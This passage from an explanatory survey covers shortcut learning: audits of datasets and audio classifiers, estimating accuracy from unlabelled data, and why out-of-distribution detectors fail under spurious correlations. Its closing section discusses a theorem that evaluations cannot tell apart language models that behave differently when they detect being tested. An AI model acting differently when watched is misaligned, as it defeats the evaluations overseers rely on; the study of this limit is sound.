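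Müller and colleagues argue that a person has to make the final judgement, because a dataset alone doesn't show which correlations are relevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water behind water birds, from those that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature found only on pictures of water birds. Anyone would reject the signature, but whether to reject the water depends on the task.

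This audit examines the dataset rather than a classifier, so it would report the same background correlation whether a developer later used the half-weight rule, the switching rule or the ideal rule.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) audit the classifier itself. They silence short segments of a recording to find out which ones most affect the classifier's output, and keep only the top tenth. Six models that can describe sounds then caption the remaining audio. They use a language model to condense the captions for each class into a few recurring concepts, and report those that at least three of the six models support.

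The audit was tested on classifiers trained on clips in which one class always came with a second sound. The shortcut counted as learned if recall, averaged over the target class and all other classes, was significantly lower on clips without that sound.

| Class and planted sound | Recall with the planted sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
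| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None about clocks |

The dog classifier did not learn to use the clock, and the audit correctly reported no clock. A method that only listed correlations in the data would have reported the clock. For birds, the audit found something but didn't identify it as wind, so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify it.

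Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they knew which sound to look for. For applause without planted laughter, the audit also listed "beep" and "explosion". They attribute "beep" to music that the silencing had cut short and "explosion" to captioning models that mislabeled the applause. Someone who didn't know what the experimenters had planted would have had to investigate both.

The audit might miss the half-weight rule, because the shortcut has only half the influence of the invariant feature and might not reach the top tenth. On familiar recordings, a switching rule would give background sounds no influence. Silencing parts of a clip could accidentally make it strange enough to trigger the switch.

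### Unlabelled data from the new environment

A developer may have unlabelled photographs from a new site. The developer can use them to see how the inputs have changed, but can't determine a classifier's accuracy from them without an assumption about the labels.

The two worlds of Lin and colleagues can be extended to show why. Suppose that in the first world, shape still matches the label 75% of the time at the new site, but colour matches it only 10% of the time. Shape and colour then point to the same label in 30% of images:

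$$0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.90=0.30.$$

In the second world, colour still matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it about 21% of the time, so shape and colour agree in 30% of images, as in the first world. If the labels are equally common and shape and colour are independent given the label, the unlabelled images and the pooled training data are the same in both worlds. A classifier that follows colour is 10% accurate in the first world and 85% accurate in the second.

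A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably predict its accuracy at a new site. The best classifier for the pooled data follows colour, with 94% confidence when shape and colour agree and 65% when they don't. Its confidence averages 85% in training, matching its accuracy, and 74% at the new site. This suggests a modest loss of accuracy, but in the first world its accuracy at the new site is only 10%. Comparing several trained copies wouldn't help either, since copies that all follow colour always agree. These calculations fit the finding in *ODP-Bench* that such estimates fail on datasets with strong shortcuts.

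Unlabelled data can be very informative under the right assumptions. Suppose the developer knows that shape matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, and that shape and colour are independent given the label. The 30% agreement rate then implies that colour now matches the label 10% of the time, so the developer can work out the classifier's accuracy without labelling any images.

### Why detectors of unusual inputs fail

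A deployed system could also check each input and refuse those that look unlike the training data. Many detectors refuse inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, but this doesn't work if a shortcut makes the classifier confident. For example, the half-weight rule makes an error at the unfamiliar shortcut value of 5, where its score is further from the boundary than any of its training scores.

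Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this failure on a classifier of land birds and water birds. In training, 50%, 70% or 90% of birds appeared against the matching background. They set a detector, which computed its score from the classifier's outputs, to accept 95% of real bird photographs, then counted how many pictures without birds it accepted as familiar.

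| Pictures without birds | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenery | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

A stronger shortcut made the detector worse on all three kinds of picture. On average, the classifier labeled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as water birds. But the shortcut explains only part of the detector's errors, because the detector accepted about 60% of the empty scenery even when the background was useless for predicting the bird. The results for scenery also varied by about 12 points between runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

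Detectors that measure distance in the classifier's internal representation did much better on unfamiliar pictures. At 70% matching, one of them accepted 0.8% of the pictures that showed neither birds nor the training backgrounds, compared with 47.5% for a detector based on the classifier's top confidence. On land and water scenery, it accepted 69.4%, compared with 74.7% for the confidence-based detector. If a classifier represents a water bird largely by the water, its representation of an empty lake is close to those of the water birds in the training data.

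Ming and colleagues explain the failure with the Gaussian model from the earlier proofs and a combination of shortcut features $s$ that passes the invariance test. If an input's invariant features favour neither class and the labels are equally common, the classifier's probability for the first class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta s}},$$

where $\beta$ is the mean of $s$ in that class divided by its variance. Their theorem states that some value of $s$ produces any chosen level of confidence short of certainty. The value need not be extreme. In the earlier example with two training environments, $s$ had mean $\sqrt2$ and variance 1, and an input with exactly the average value of $s$ and no sign of either animal would be classified with 98% confidence.

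The problem persists in recent work. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a detector designed for models with unknown shortcuts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar failure in language models, where misleading associations in the training text lead the model to repeat false statements consistently and with high confidence. Standard detectors miss these errors, and larger models also make them.

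A detector that measured an input's distance from the training data could help with both test cases. The value 5 lies far outside the half-weight rule's training range. On inputs from a distant site, the background part of the switching rule's representation is nonzero, which almost never happens in training. The detector would therefore flag nearly all of these inputs before anyone had labelled them. But if it worked on the raw inputs, it would also flag them for the ideal classifier, which handles them correctly, so a warning would show only that the input was unfamiliar. And when a new environment reverses a familiar correlation, as in Colored MNIST, the detector would find nothing unusual, because every combination of shape and colour has occurred in training.

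### When behaviour depends on being tested

All these tests rely on the assumption that being tested doesn't change how a model behaves. Santos-Grueiro (2026) drops that assumption for language models in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, and treats alignment as a property of how a model would behave in all possible interactions. An evaluation covers only some of those interactions. The model may also detect a signal that correlates with being evaluated, such as the style of the questions.

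The theorem concerns two hypotheses about a model, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include models whose behaviour depends on the evaluation signal.
- $\theta$ and $\theta'$ imply the same behaviour in every interaction that the evaluation covers, but different behaviour in some others.

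Every possible set of results $D$ then has the same probability under both hypotheses:

$$P_\theta(D)=P_{\theta'}(D).$$

No test based on those results can determine which hypothesis is true, and repeating the same evaluation doesn't help. This conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, as it does for classifiers that agree on every training input. Such a pair might exist because a model's behavior depends on the evaluation signal, but the theorem doesn't establish that any particular model behaves this way. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and adds that evaluations can still reveal violations within the interactions they cover.
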